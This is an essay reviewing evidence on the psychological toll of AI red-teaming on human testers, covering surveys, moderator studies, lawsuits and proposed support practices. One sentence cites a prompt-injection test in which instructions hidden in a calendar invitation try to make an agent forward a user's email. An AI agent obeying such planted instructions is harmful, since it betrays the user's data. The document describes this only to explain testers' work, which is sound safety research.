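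Pendse and colleagues' best answer to the objection that nobody gets hurt is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the original, published in 1963, an experimenter told people to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes in a memory test. The participants didn't know the shocks were fake. In the later version, by Mel Slater and colleagues, participants knew the learner was a computer-generated woman, but they still showed physical signs of stress when they gave her shocks.

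Some participants could neither see nor hear the learner and communicated with her only by text, much as a tester does with a chatbot. Their stress also rose above its starting level, but by less than that of participants who could see and hear her, so the version most like red-teaming had the weaker effect. Pendse and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that harming a virtual person can cause "extended states of distress", but a faster heart rate during a task doesn't show that distress continued afterwards.

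The learner was also the victim, whereas a chatbot is more often asked to be an accomplice. A tester who asks for help poisoning a neighbour isn't doing anything to the chatbot, and the neighbour never appears. The comparison works better when the chatbot plays the victim, as when a tester checks whether it will play a child in a sexual conversation.

### Sleep and hours among 67 content workers

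*AURA* is the main source of figures on red-teamers' hours. Researchers from the University of Minnesota and Microsoft ran an anonymous survey and interviews between June and August 2023. They recruited people through their own contacts, technology companies, outside vendors and referrals from people they reached. Sixty-seven people completed the survey, 22 gave interviews and 14 later attended workshops about the findings. Participants moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and many did more than one.

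Only nine of the 67 people surveyed did red-teaming. Five of those nine also labelled data or moderated content, so their symptoms could have come from that other work. Eight of the nine dealt with hate speech, and eight with self-harm.

The red-teamers reported a median of 15 hours of exposure to content a week and 1.5 continuous hours a day. With only nine people, one or two different recruits could have changed either median. Some of those hours were probably less unpleasant than others, since the survey also counted subjects such as misinformation. Even so, 15 hours is more than six times the 2¼ hours a week that the schedule suggested earlier allows for disturbing material.

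Of the 67 people, about 61% worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and about 45% spent more than four consecutive hours a day on it. On average, they rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, with an average rating of 2.56 on a seven-point scale.

People with more exposure tended to sleep worse. Poor sleep had a correlation of 0.36 with weekly hours and 0.43 with contiguous hours. Weekly hours therefore statistically account for about 13% of the variation in sleep, and contiguous hours for about 18%, so most of the variation had to do with something else.

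The two correlations are too close to show whether long stretches of work do more damage than long weeks. The difference matters because breaks would help with long stretches but not with long weeks. If all 67 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.55 for weekly hours and from 0.21 to 0.61 for contiguous hours. People who work long weeks probably also work long stretches, so each measure may partly reflect the other.

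The correlations also don't show that exposure caused the poor sleep. Suppose one company has moderators who work eight-hour night shifts and red-teamers who work for 90 minutes in the afternoon. The moderators would report longer contiguous hours and worse sleep, but the night shift could be the cause. Poor sleep could also lengthen the hours, since someone who has slept badly may read slowly and need longer to finish the day's quota. And someone having a miserable month may both rate their sleep lower and overestimate their hours.

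The survey could also have missed a real effect if the people who slept worst had left the job before it reached them. The only way to be fairly sure would be to assign people at random to shorter or longer stretches and compare how their sleep changes.

*AURA* quotes people describing effects that an average can't show. One survey respondent could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts about crimes against children or severe violence. An interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Two respondents went over past decisions outside working hours and had intrusive thoughts and feelings of guilt. *AURA* gives most of its quotations without the person's job, so these people may have been moderators rather than testers.

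The researchers showed workshop participants 11 problems they had identified and asked whether these were accurate. Participants agreed most strongly with six, including psychological and physical symptoms from creating or analysing harmful content. Moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. This seems to be only weak evidence against Pendse and colleagues' argument, because just one workshop participant described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. If moral injury comes mainly from playing the attacker, people who mostly moderate and label content would be less likely than testers to recognise it.

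The figures also date from 2023, when AI red-teaming was not yet an established full-time profession. The researchers think this may explain the red-teamers' shorter hours. One red-teamer said their team was already "always overbooked". People who now do the work full time could have much more exposure.

### How distressed moderators are

Larger surveys of moderators exist, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few very recent studies have measured moderators' well-being or tried to improve it, with little agreement on what to measure.

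*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. Of these, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Only 6.9% scored in the healthy range, and 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. Just over half scored above the cutoff between the general population and people with clinical problems.

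Pendse and colleagues cite the same survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators, but that is the share who scored outside the healthy range, including those with low or mild distress. Just over a third had moderate to severe distress, which is still high.

Content moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. But the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant when Spence et al. also controlled for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, received feedback about the value of their work and felt bad about taking breaks. They conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback help protect moderators from the effects of the material.

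The analysis doesn't establish this, though it may be right. The researchers don't report whether daily exposure goes with less extra distress among people with supportive colleagues than among people without them, which they would need to find to show that such colleagues are protective. Moderators who see the worst material might work for companies that also treat them badly in other ways. Distress could also make people feel guilty about taking breaks, as the researchers acknowledge.

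People who were suffering may have been more willing to fill in the survey. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators answered. Of those 160, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and 24.4% were in the healthy range. Daily exposure was again associated with more distress, about 4.6 points on the 40-point scale.

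The lower rate may be closer to the truth, or the company may be a better place to work than most. Its moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly based in Asia, while the largest group in the earlier survey was in Europe. A manager can't assume that either rate applies to a red team, because the work differs. Moderators may judge up to a thousand items in a shift, far more than a red-teamer could produce by hand, but red-teamers have to invent theirs.

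Some moderators have received a diagnosis, which a questionnaire score alone can't provide. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD seen at a hospital in Barcelona. A case report can't show how common PTSD is among moderators, and this patient wasn't a red-teamer.

### Testers who enjoy the work

Many people like red-teaming. Anthropic's early testers reportedly enjoyed it, and a tester quoted by Pendse and colleagues called it "a strategic dance with the AI". It can have the appeal of a puzzle or a practical joke. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews didn't feel affected enough to use the support services on offer. Another participant found the content hard to see but the work rewarding, because it kept vulnerable users safe.

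Even moderation can be better for well-being than other jobs. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 of the moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said the move had improved their well-being.

Much red-teaming involves no disturbing material. A tester who hides instructions in a calendar invitation to see whether an agent will forward a user's email may never read anything cruel. The same is true of most tests of fraud, software security or leaked passwords. *AURA* set out to study people who handle harmful content, so its nine red-teamers probably saw worse material than the average tester does.

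Enjoyment doesn't rule out harm, though, as the mixed feelings in the Korean study showed. People also get used to the material, and an *AURA* interviewee warned that becoming "hardened" to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. A red-teamer who says the work no longer bothers them may be well, but may also rate as mild an answer that would shock a new colleague, and the campaign would then miss a failure.

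### Overwork and worry about AI

Testers can also become ill from the work without seeing anything gruesome. On September 22, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. According to Lee Won-ji's *Are We Making a Monster?* (2026), an account of the story in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, four people familiar with the matter linked this to intensive testing before new model releases. They also mentioned how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

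The first explanation is overwork. External testers often get a model shortly before its release, and SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings in four days. A tester on that kind of schedule could be exhausted by the end of the week even without reading anything disturbing.

The second is worry about AI itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) drew on months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Axios admitted that their vague warnings were impossible to check. The article is evidence that people in the industry are frightened, though it doesn't show that red-teamers are more frightened than their colleagues. But a red-teamer may be the first person to see a new model do something dangerous, and may have to keep quiet about it.

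The reports from the institute don't show how common such problems are. "Several" employees could be a large share of one small team or a small share of the whole staff. People in other demanding government jobs also take stress leave.

A manager can't tell these problems apart by asking how well people sleep. Three testers might all rate their sleep at two out of five, one because they keep seeing an image from a session, another because they are thinking about a report due in the morning, and the third because they are worried about what the model will be able to do next year. Moving the first to fraud testing might help, but the second would be just as tired there and the third just as worried. The second needs a later deadline or help with the work. The third may be right to worry, and may need to talk to someone who is allowed to know what they saw.

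It therefore helps to ask testers what keeps them awake, and whether it fades over a free weekend or after a change of subject. Ordinary tiredness should ease with rest, but trauma may not, and free time may even give intrusive thoughts more room. One person can easily have all three problems, particularly if a company rushes its testing of child abuse content in the week before a release.

### Contractors in court

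Public evidence of harm to red-teamers is hard to find because of confidentiality rules and people's frequent reluctance to talk about their mental health. Pendse and colleagues note that American workplace safety laws gained support after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, in which garment workers died in full view of the public. They doubt that anything so visible will happen to red-teamers. Lawsuits are one of the few ways complaints about this kind of work become public.

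In the best-known case, six contractors sued Scale AI, the company for which Oathout and colleagues wrote their guide to cyber testing. The contractors worked as "taskers" on its platform Outlier. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, on the website ClassAction.org, reports that they want to represent thousands of others. The six accuse Scale AI, Outlier and a third company, Smart Ecosystem, of negligently failing to provide a safe workplace. According to the complaint, the work repeatedly exposed taskers to images, videos and prompts about suicidal thoughts, sexual predation and child abuse.

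The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, as pending in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The claimed injuries include depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury. The moral injury claim is unusual because a court would have to treat guilt or shame as an injury caused by the work. The status of the case in late 2026 is unclear. A complaint gives only one side's account, and only a ruling on the evidence would show whether the work caused these injuries. Taskers do many kinds of AI training work, so not all of them played the attacker.

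Such claims may never reach a public ruling. Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* describes a similar case brought by a woman who had moderated TikTok videos for a contractor, Telus. The judge sent her claim to arbitration because she had signed an arbitration agreement with Telus. Arbitrators usually hear evidence in private, so other workers may learn little from the outcome.

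Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to content moderators diagnosed with PTSD, and Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that found a moderator's mental health condition to be work-related. The ruling is better evidence that the work caused the harm, because a company may settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. If a red-teamer sued, the court would probably have to decide whether an employer is responsible for the effects of something the tester thought up, which wasn't an issue for the moderators.

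## Supporting testers and checking that support works

Compensation comes after somebody has been hurt, so employers also need ways to prevent the harm. Researchers have proposed many and tested a few on content moderators or volunteers doing similar work, but they seem to have published no trials on AI red-teamers.

### Before the work starts

Applicants need an accurate description of the job. *AURA* recommends that advertisements list the kinds of content people will see. One of its interviewees had expected "a really easy job", and a workshop participant called the advertisement for an opening on their own team "absurdly vague". The researchers also suggest showing recruits AI-generated examples of each kind of content. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces later distress, but it gives people a fair chance to turn the job down.

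A red-teamer's job description has to cover writing harmful content as well as reading it. "You may see harmful content" would apply equally to a moderator's job. A better description might specify that the tester will write messages in the voice of an adult grooming a child, in up to three sessions a week, and read the model's replies.

Consent means little if people lose their jobs for refusing. A red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* suggested asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering them other assignments. Employers should ask again when the work changes. Someone who agreed to test a chatbot by text may not want to hear the same answers in a realistic voice. Pendse and colleagues note that moderators find disturbing videos much harder to watch with the sound on.

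Gillespie and colleagues mention another untested proposal, letting testers choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. A simple version would let each tester list subjects they will not work on, without giving reasons, because some would otherwise have to tell a manager that they were abused as children.

Some employers also screen applicants psychologically. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (De Villa and Edwards, 2026) evaluates a questionnaire for applicants at TaskUs, a company that supplies content moderators. The questionnaire measures adaptability, the tendency to dwell on things, and sociability. Among 336 moderators in the Philippines who had answered it before they were hired, scores predicted later stress, burnout and resilience, with effect sizes between −0.33 and 0.38. Most of the researchers work for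 TaskUs.

An employer that screened applicants using even the strongest of these links would reject many people who could do the job. Suppose a quarter of applicants would become seriously distressed, roughly the rate Spence and DeMarco found at one company, and the employer rejects the quarter with the worst scores. If score and distress have a correlation of 0.38 and both follow a bell curve, then out of every 100 applicants, about 15 of the 25 rejected would have coped, and about 15 of the 75 hired would still become distressed.

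Screening can also discriminate. Questions about dwelling on bad experiences may exclude people with a history of depression, and questions about sociability may exclude some autistic people. A red team could lose the testers it needs, since many attacks in the Korean study drew on participants' own experience of prejudice. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids medical examinations before a conditional job offer, and a psychological test that can reveal a mental disorder may count as one. Britain's Equality Act restricts health questions before an offer. An employer would run less risk by giving the questionnaire after hiring, with the tester's agreement, and using it to plan training and assignments.

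### While testers are working

Testers should be able to stop at any time without giving a reason or losing pay. A crowdworker who earns $8 for five conversations and stops during the third loses money unless the company pays the full $8. A salaried tester keeps the day's pay but may miss a quota, so the company should also lower the quota. Gillespie and colleagues list opt-outs and breaks among the possible protections, but cite no test of how well they work for red-teamers.

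What people do during breaks may matter. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that added cute or awe-inspiring pictures to moderators' breaks. Experienced moderators reported more stress. Pendse and colleagues suggest regularly reminding red-teamers of the good things people make with AI. This differs from showing pictures during breaks, but it is similar enough that a team should try it on a few willing testers first.

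Blurring has better evidence, although it comes from content moderation. Savio and colleagues summarise studies in which blurring and other filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. In the *AURA* survey, participants rated video and audio speed controls most useful, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. People with longer unbroken exposure tended to find blurring more useful. Yet about a third of participants could turn off video and never did, and one interviewee needed to see unfiltered images to understand the context. It would make sense to turn filters on by default and let testers remove them when necessary.

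Much red-teaming produces text, which testers can't judge while it is blurred, so the software could instead hide an answer until the tester clicks on it. Someone testing a voice model could read a transcript and listen only when the tone matters. Nobody seems to have tested these ideas on red-teamers.

Prepared prompts suit routine checks after a patch, and one tester found them reassuring because somebody else had written them. But a team that used only prepared prompts would find few new strategies. Varying assignments is also only a proposal for red-teamers, which Pendse and colleagues took from advice to managers on preventing compassion fatigue in social workers. Rotation provides this variety if the next assignment is really different.

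### Leaving the role behind

Pendse and colleagues propose two practices for red-teamers that actors already use. *De-roling* is a routine for separating oneself from a role after playing it. *Debriefing* means talking to other people about what playing the role was like.

Some actors think of their character as a separate person, such as a friend, to keep track of which thoughts and traits are their own. Few testers playing a stalker will want to think of the character as a friend, so Pendse and colleagues suggest picturing a coworker instead. Actors may also go to a separate room to leave the role. A tester who works from home could instead keep a separate computer profile, under a different name, only for attacks.

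A ten-minute routine based on these ideas might go like this:

1. Save the log, close the conversation and sign out of the attack profile.
2. Write two sentences that separate the character from yourself, such as "The stalker wanted her address. I wanted to know whether the model would give it to him."
3. Write down something about your own life that has nothing to do with the character, such as who is coming to dinner. Keep or delete these notes, but don't file them with the log.
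4. Leave the room for five minutes, preferably to go outdoors.
5. Return to an ordinary task rather than another attack.

The employer should pay for the ten minutes, or people will skip the routine when they are busy.

A routine that sounds sensible may still have no effect. Pendse and colleagues also repeat advice that journalists should imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested this with 202 online workers who viewed graphic images in simulated content moderation. They found no evidence that it affected intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood, and concluded that nobody should recommend it to moderators. De-roling could still help, because it aims to separate a role from the self rather than to soften an image, but it needs its own test.

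One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews preferred a walk or a game of Tetris after seeing a disturbing image. Tetris has some support from laboratory studies, in which people who played it soon after a distressing film had fewer intrusive memories of the film. Tetris may help less when someone is upset about a message they wrote.

A debriefing could take 20 minutes at the end of the day, with four to six testers and a facilitator who is not their manager. Testers can say what role they played, how it felt, and how they felt when an attack worked, but nobody has to speak. They don't describe the output in detail, because that would expose the others to it. Pendse and colleagues hope testers will learn that others have similar reactions. Someone who felt proud of getting a horrible answer might then be less likely to think something is wrong with them.

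Pendse and colleagues propose discussing successful strategies at the same meeting. A separate meeting would be better when newcomers are present, because hearing about old attacks could narrow their thinking too early.

Group debriefing is not a treatment for trauma. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises against psychologically focused debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. A badly shaken tester should be able to see a qualified professional instead of having to go over the session in front of colleagues.

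### Colleagues and counsellors

*Content moderator coping strategies* uses data from the 2024 moderator survey to study how moderators coped. About 83% said they talked to colleagues about distressing work, and they were less distressed and had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't. Talking to people outside work had no detectable association with either. Moderators whose employers offered well-being services were also less distressed, but those who used the services were no less distressed than those who didn't.

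The researchers suggest that the services may not have suited moderators. Another possibility is that counselling worked, but the people who went had been the most distressed. The following invented example shows how this could happen.

Of 90 moderators, 35 score 20 on the 40-point distress scale and 55 score 8. Counselling reduces a score of 20 to 12 and leaves a score of 8 unchanged. Thirty people from each group go. Afterwards, the averages are

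users: (30 × 12 + 30 × 8) ÷ 60 = 10

non-users: (5 × 20 + 25 × 8) ÷ 30 = 10

A survey would find no difference, even though counselling had taken eight points off the score of every distressed person who went.

The finding about colleagues could instead overstate how much talking to them helps. People often withdraw when they feel awful, so keeping quiet at work may be a result of distress rather than a cause. Friendly workplaces may also have both more conversation and better conditions. The survey measured everything at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

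Spence and DeMarco repeated the comparison at a company whose service was designed for moderators. People who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. About 61% of the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Those are good reasons to offer a service, though people's belief that it helped is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

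About 31% of the moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the others. Worried people may still go to counselling but say little. *Content moderator coping strategies* cites a 2019 *Intercept* report on a letter claiming that counsellors were pressured to reveal confidential information about Facebook moderators. Red-teamers' counsellors should therefore work for an outside organisation whose contract forbids it to give the employer names or notes.

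Colleagues can also pass on distress. BBC Science Focus' *Content moderators pay a psychological toll to keep social media clean* describes research on criminal justice staff who rely too much on struggling colleagues, which the researchers call "trauma contagion". Pendse and colleagues propose a peer support programme for red-teamers that would pay current and former content moderators to act as supporters. It would help if the supporter wasn't working on the same material that week. Organised peer support for red-teamers is still only a proposal, and the surveys give more direct evidence for informal conversation.

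### Telling testers what was fixed

Red-teamers often don't know what happened to the problems they found. *AURA* recommends a regular newsletter about how people's work has made a product safer. In the survey *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, moderators who received feedback about the value of their work were less distressed. But nobody has shown that such feedback reduces distress in red-teamers.

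The news should be specific, for example that the attack a tester reported on Tuesday failed in all 50 attempts on the patched model. If the company decides not to fix a problem, it should say so and explain why. A cheerful newsletter that leaves out the failures could add to a tester's sense of having failed to prevent harm. If a team is comparing model versions without telling testers which is which, it has to hold the news until the testers have finished.

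### Training people to be resilient

Some employers train moderators to cope before they show signs of distress. Savio and colleagues describe an early test of a TaskUs programme that taught emotional control and ways of coping. In the test, which Steiger and colleagues published in 2022, moderators' burnout and secondary traumatic stress did not worsen between their second week and third month in the job.

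Savio and colleagues then studied a revised programme over a longer period. They surveyed 311 moderators during their first three months and again after five to ten months. They also had results for 131 of these moderators after 11 to 16 months. TaskUs ran the sessions in paid time, and 80–90% of employees attended. The activities included role play, music, games and exercises for calming the nervous system.

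Among the 131, average secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change that could easily be due to chance. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a similar scale. The paper's abstract lists burnout among the scores that showed a "decline", but a higher score means more burnout. Resilience and satisfaction from helping people fell slightly.

The study had no control group, so the moderators might have had the same results without training. The company had also screened them before hiring, and some may have left because they were struggling. Based on the published averages, the 180 moderators without a third result began with an average secondary traumatic stress score of about 21.8, slightly worse than that of the 131 who had one. Some of the 180 had not worked there long enough to have a third result.

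In its announcement of the study, TaskUs described the stable scores as "proving" that such programmes work. The researchers, who are TaskUs employees, acknowledge in the paper that they can't draw firm conclusions about cause. They argue that denying moderators support just to have a control group would be unethical. A company could avoid this problem by offering everyone counselling and giving a random half the training three months before the other half. For red-teamers, the existing studies show only that such training is practical to run in a similar job.

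### Why testers may not get help

Gillespie and colleagues warn that people at a red-teaming event may have needed the therapists even when, as organisers sometimes point out, nobody used them. A visitor to a hacking conference might not want to be seen asking for a therapist, or might feel fine until they try to sleep the following night. Organisers could contact everyone a week later and again after a month to ask how they are and offer help.

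At work, a person's contract may keep them from getting support. All 67 people in the *AURA* survey said they had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues mention a contract moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

A contractor's benefits may also end on the last day of the campaign, before any problem becomes obvious. The company could pay for counselling for six months afterwards. As a longer-term solution, Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation of red-teamers modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It could arrange health insurance for people on short contracts and bargain for paid time to de-role.

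Confidentiality agreements can make testers afraid to speak. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover feelings, so testers from different companies could support each other without discussing vulnerabilities. Testers who could lose their jobs need more certainty, so the agreement should state that they can discuss the work with a doctor, therapist or lawyer, and can tell anyone how it affected them.

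Gillespie and colleagues note that monitoring testers' well-being can become workplace surveillance, and that bad results increase an employer's legal risk. Employers might therefore avoid asking, and testers might lie if they suspect that a low mood score will lead to less work.

In a small team, averages can reveal one person's score. Suppose six testers have an average distress score of 10. One leaves, and the average for the other five is 8. If those five scores haven't changed, anyone can work out that the person who left scored 20. An outside organisation should hold the answers and report only on groups large enough to prevent this. It should contact a tester directly if that tester's answers suggest they need help.

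Testers can also monitor themselves privately. Pendse and colleagues describe a method journalists use to list how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, bodies and beliefs about their work. One tester might write "I drink on weeknights, snap at my sister, wake at four and think the testing is pointless". If two of these happen in the same week, it may be time to ask for different work. Nobody has tested this method on red-teamers either.

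*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* found no agreed measure. A team that wants to know whether its support works can at least use the same questionnaire before the first session and throughout the campaign. If it changed questionnaires halfway through, testers could appear to improve or get worse only because the questions had changed.

### Would support produce more varied attacks?

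Pendse and colleagues argue that support could lead to more inventive attacks. This argument holds only if support reduces stress, lower stress makes testers more creative, and their more creative ideas include more strategies that work. No published trial seems to have tested any of these steps on red-teamers. The moderator surveys provide indirect evidence for the first step only.

Kristin Byron and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis of experiments that the effect of stress on creativity depended on the kind and degree of stress. People were more creative under mild pressure from being judged, but less creative when that pressure was strong. Stress that they could not control also reduced creativity.

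If these results apply to red-teaming, the right to stop and a choice of topics might help more than a relaxation class, because they give testers more control. Removing all pressure might not help, since a little competition could encourage new ideas. But being judged on an experimental task is very different from writing in the voice of a child abuser, so the results may not carry over.

The overall effect could also be tiny even if every step is real. Suppose support lowers stress by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation less stress raises creativity by 0.2, and each standard deviation more creativity raises the number of working strategies by 0.3. These numbers are invented. The gain would be

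0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018 standard deviations

which no red team would notice. Support might have a larger effect by another route, if it persuades more people with different backgrounds to join the team or stay on it.

Support also takes time. On a day with one 45-minute session, adding ten minutes of de-roling and a 20-minute debriefing would bring the total to 75 minutes. Testers would have to find two thirds more strategies in each session to keep the same yield per paid hour. That seems unlikely, but employers should be willing to pay to protect testers even if the number of attacks doesn't rise.

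### A trial that could test the idea

A trial could recruit 60 testers who have already agreed to work on the same disturbing subject. All would have counselling, the right to stop and the other basic protections. The researchers would randomly assign half to the de-roling routine and debriefings, while the others took ordinary breaks of the same length. If the breaks were shorter, any benefit of the routine and debriefings might come from the extra rest.

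Each tester would do three 45-minute sessions a week for four weeks, or nine hours in total, on a model that stayed the same throughout. The debriefings would not cover attack strategies, because testers who shared tips might all start trying the same things. Testers would answer a distress questionnaire before the trial, every week during it, and one and three months afterwards. Raters who didn't know which group a tester was in would count the distinct strategies that worked.

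If distress fell and the number of strategies stayed the same, the support would still be worth having, but the argument about creativity would look weaker. If testers found more strategies without feeling better, the routine might have worked by helping them think about their attacks rather than by reducing their stress. A difference in dropout rates would also matter, because a group can look healthier after its most distressed members leave.

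With 30 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, it would need about 175 people in each group, so several companies would probably have to take part. Even then it could not detect a gain as small as 0.018. If the groups found equally varied attacks, that result would rule out only a large benefit.

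### What the law requires

General workplace safety law covers some of these risks. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect employees' health, safety and welfare as far as is reasonably practicable. This includes mental health, and employers must assess the risk of work-related stress. They also have duties to others their business may put at risk, who can include contractors.

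American federal law fits red-teaming less well. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm". Psychological harm doesn't fit easily into that wording, and the duty is owed to employees, so it may not protect freelance testers. Neither law sets a maximum number of hours for red-teaming or mentions de-roling, so an employer has to assess the work and decide what protection is reasonable.

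Testers who check whether a model can produce child abuse imagery may create illegal images if they succeed. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out these tests. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards, including support for testers' well-being.

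The announcement did not itself authorise anyone. Before planning such a test, an organisation should get legal advice on whether the power is in force, whether its own authorisation covers the work and what welfare conditions apply. An authorised employer would still have its ordinary duty to protect testers' health.
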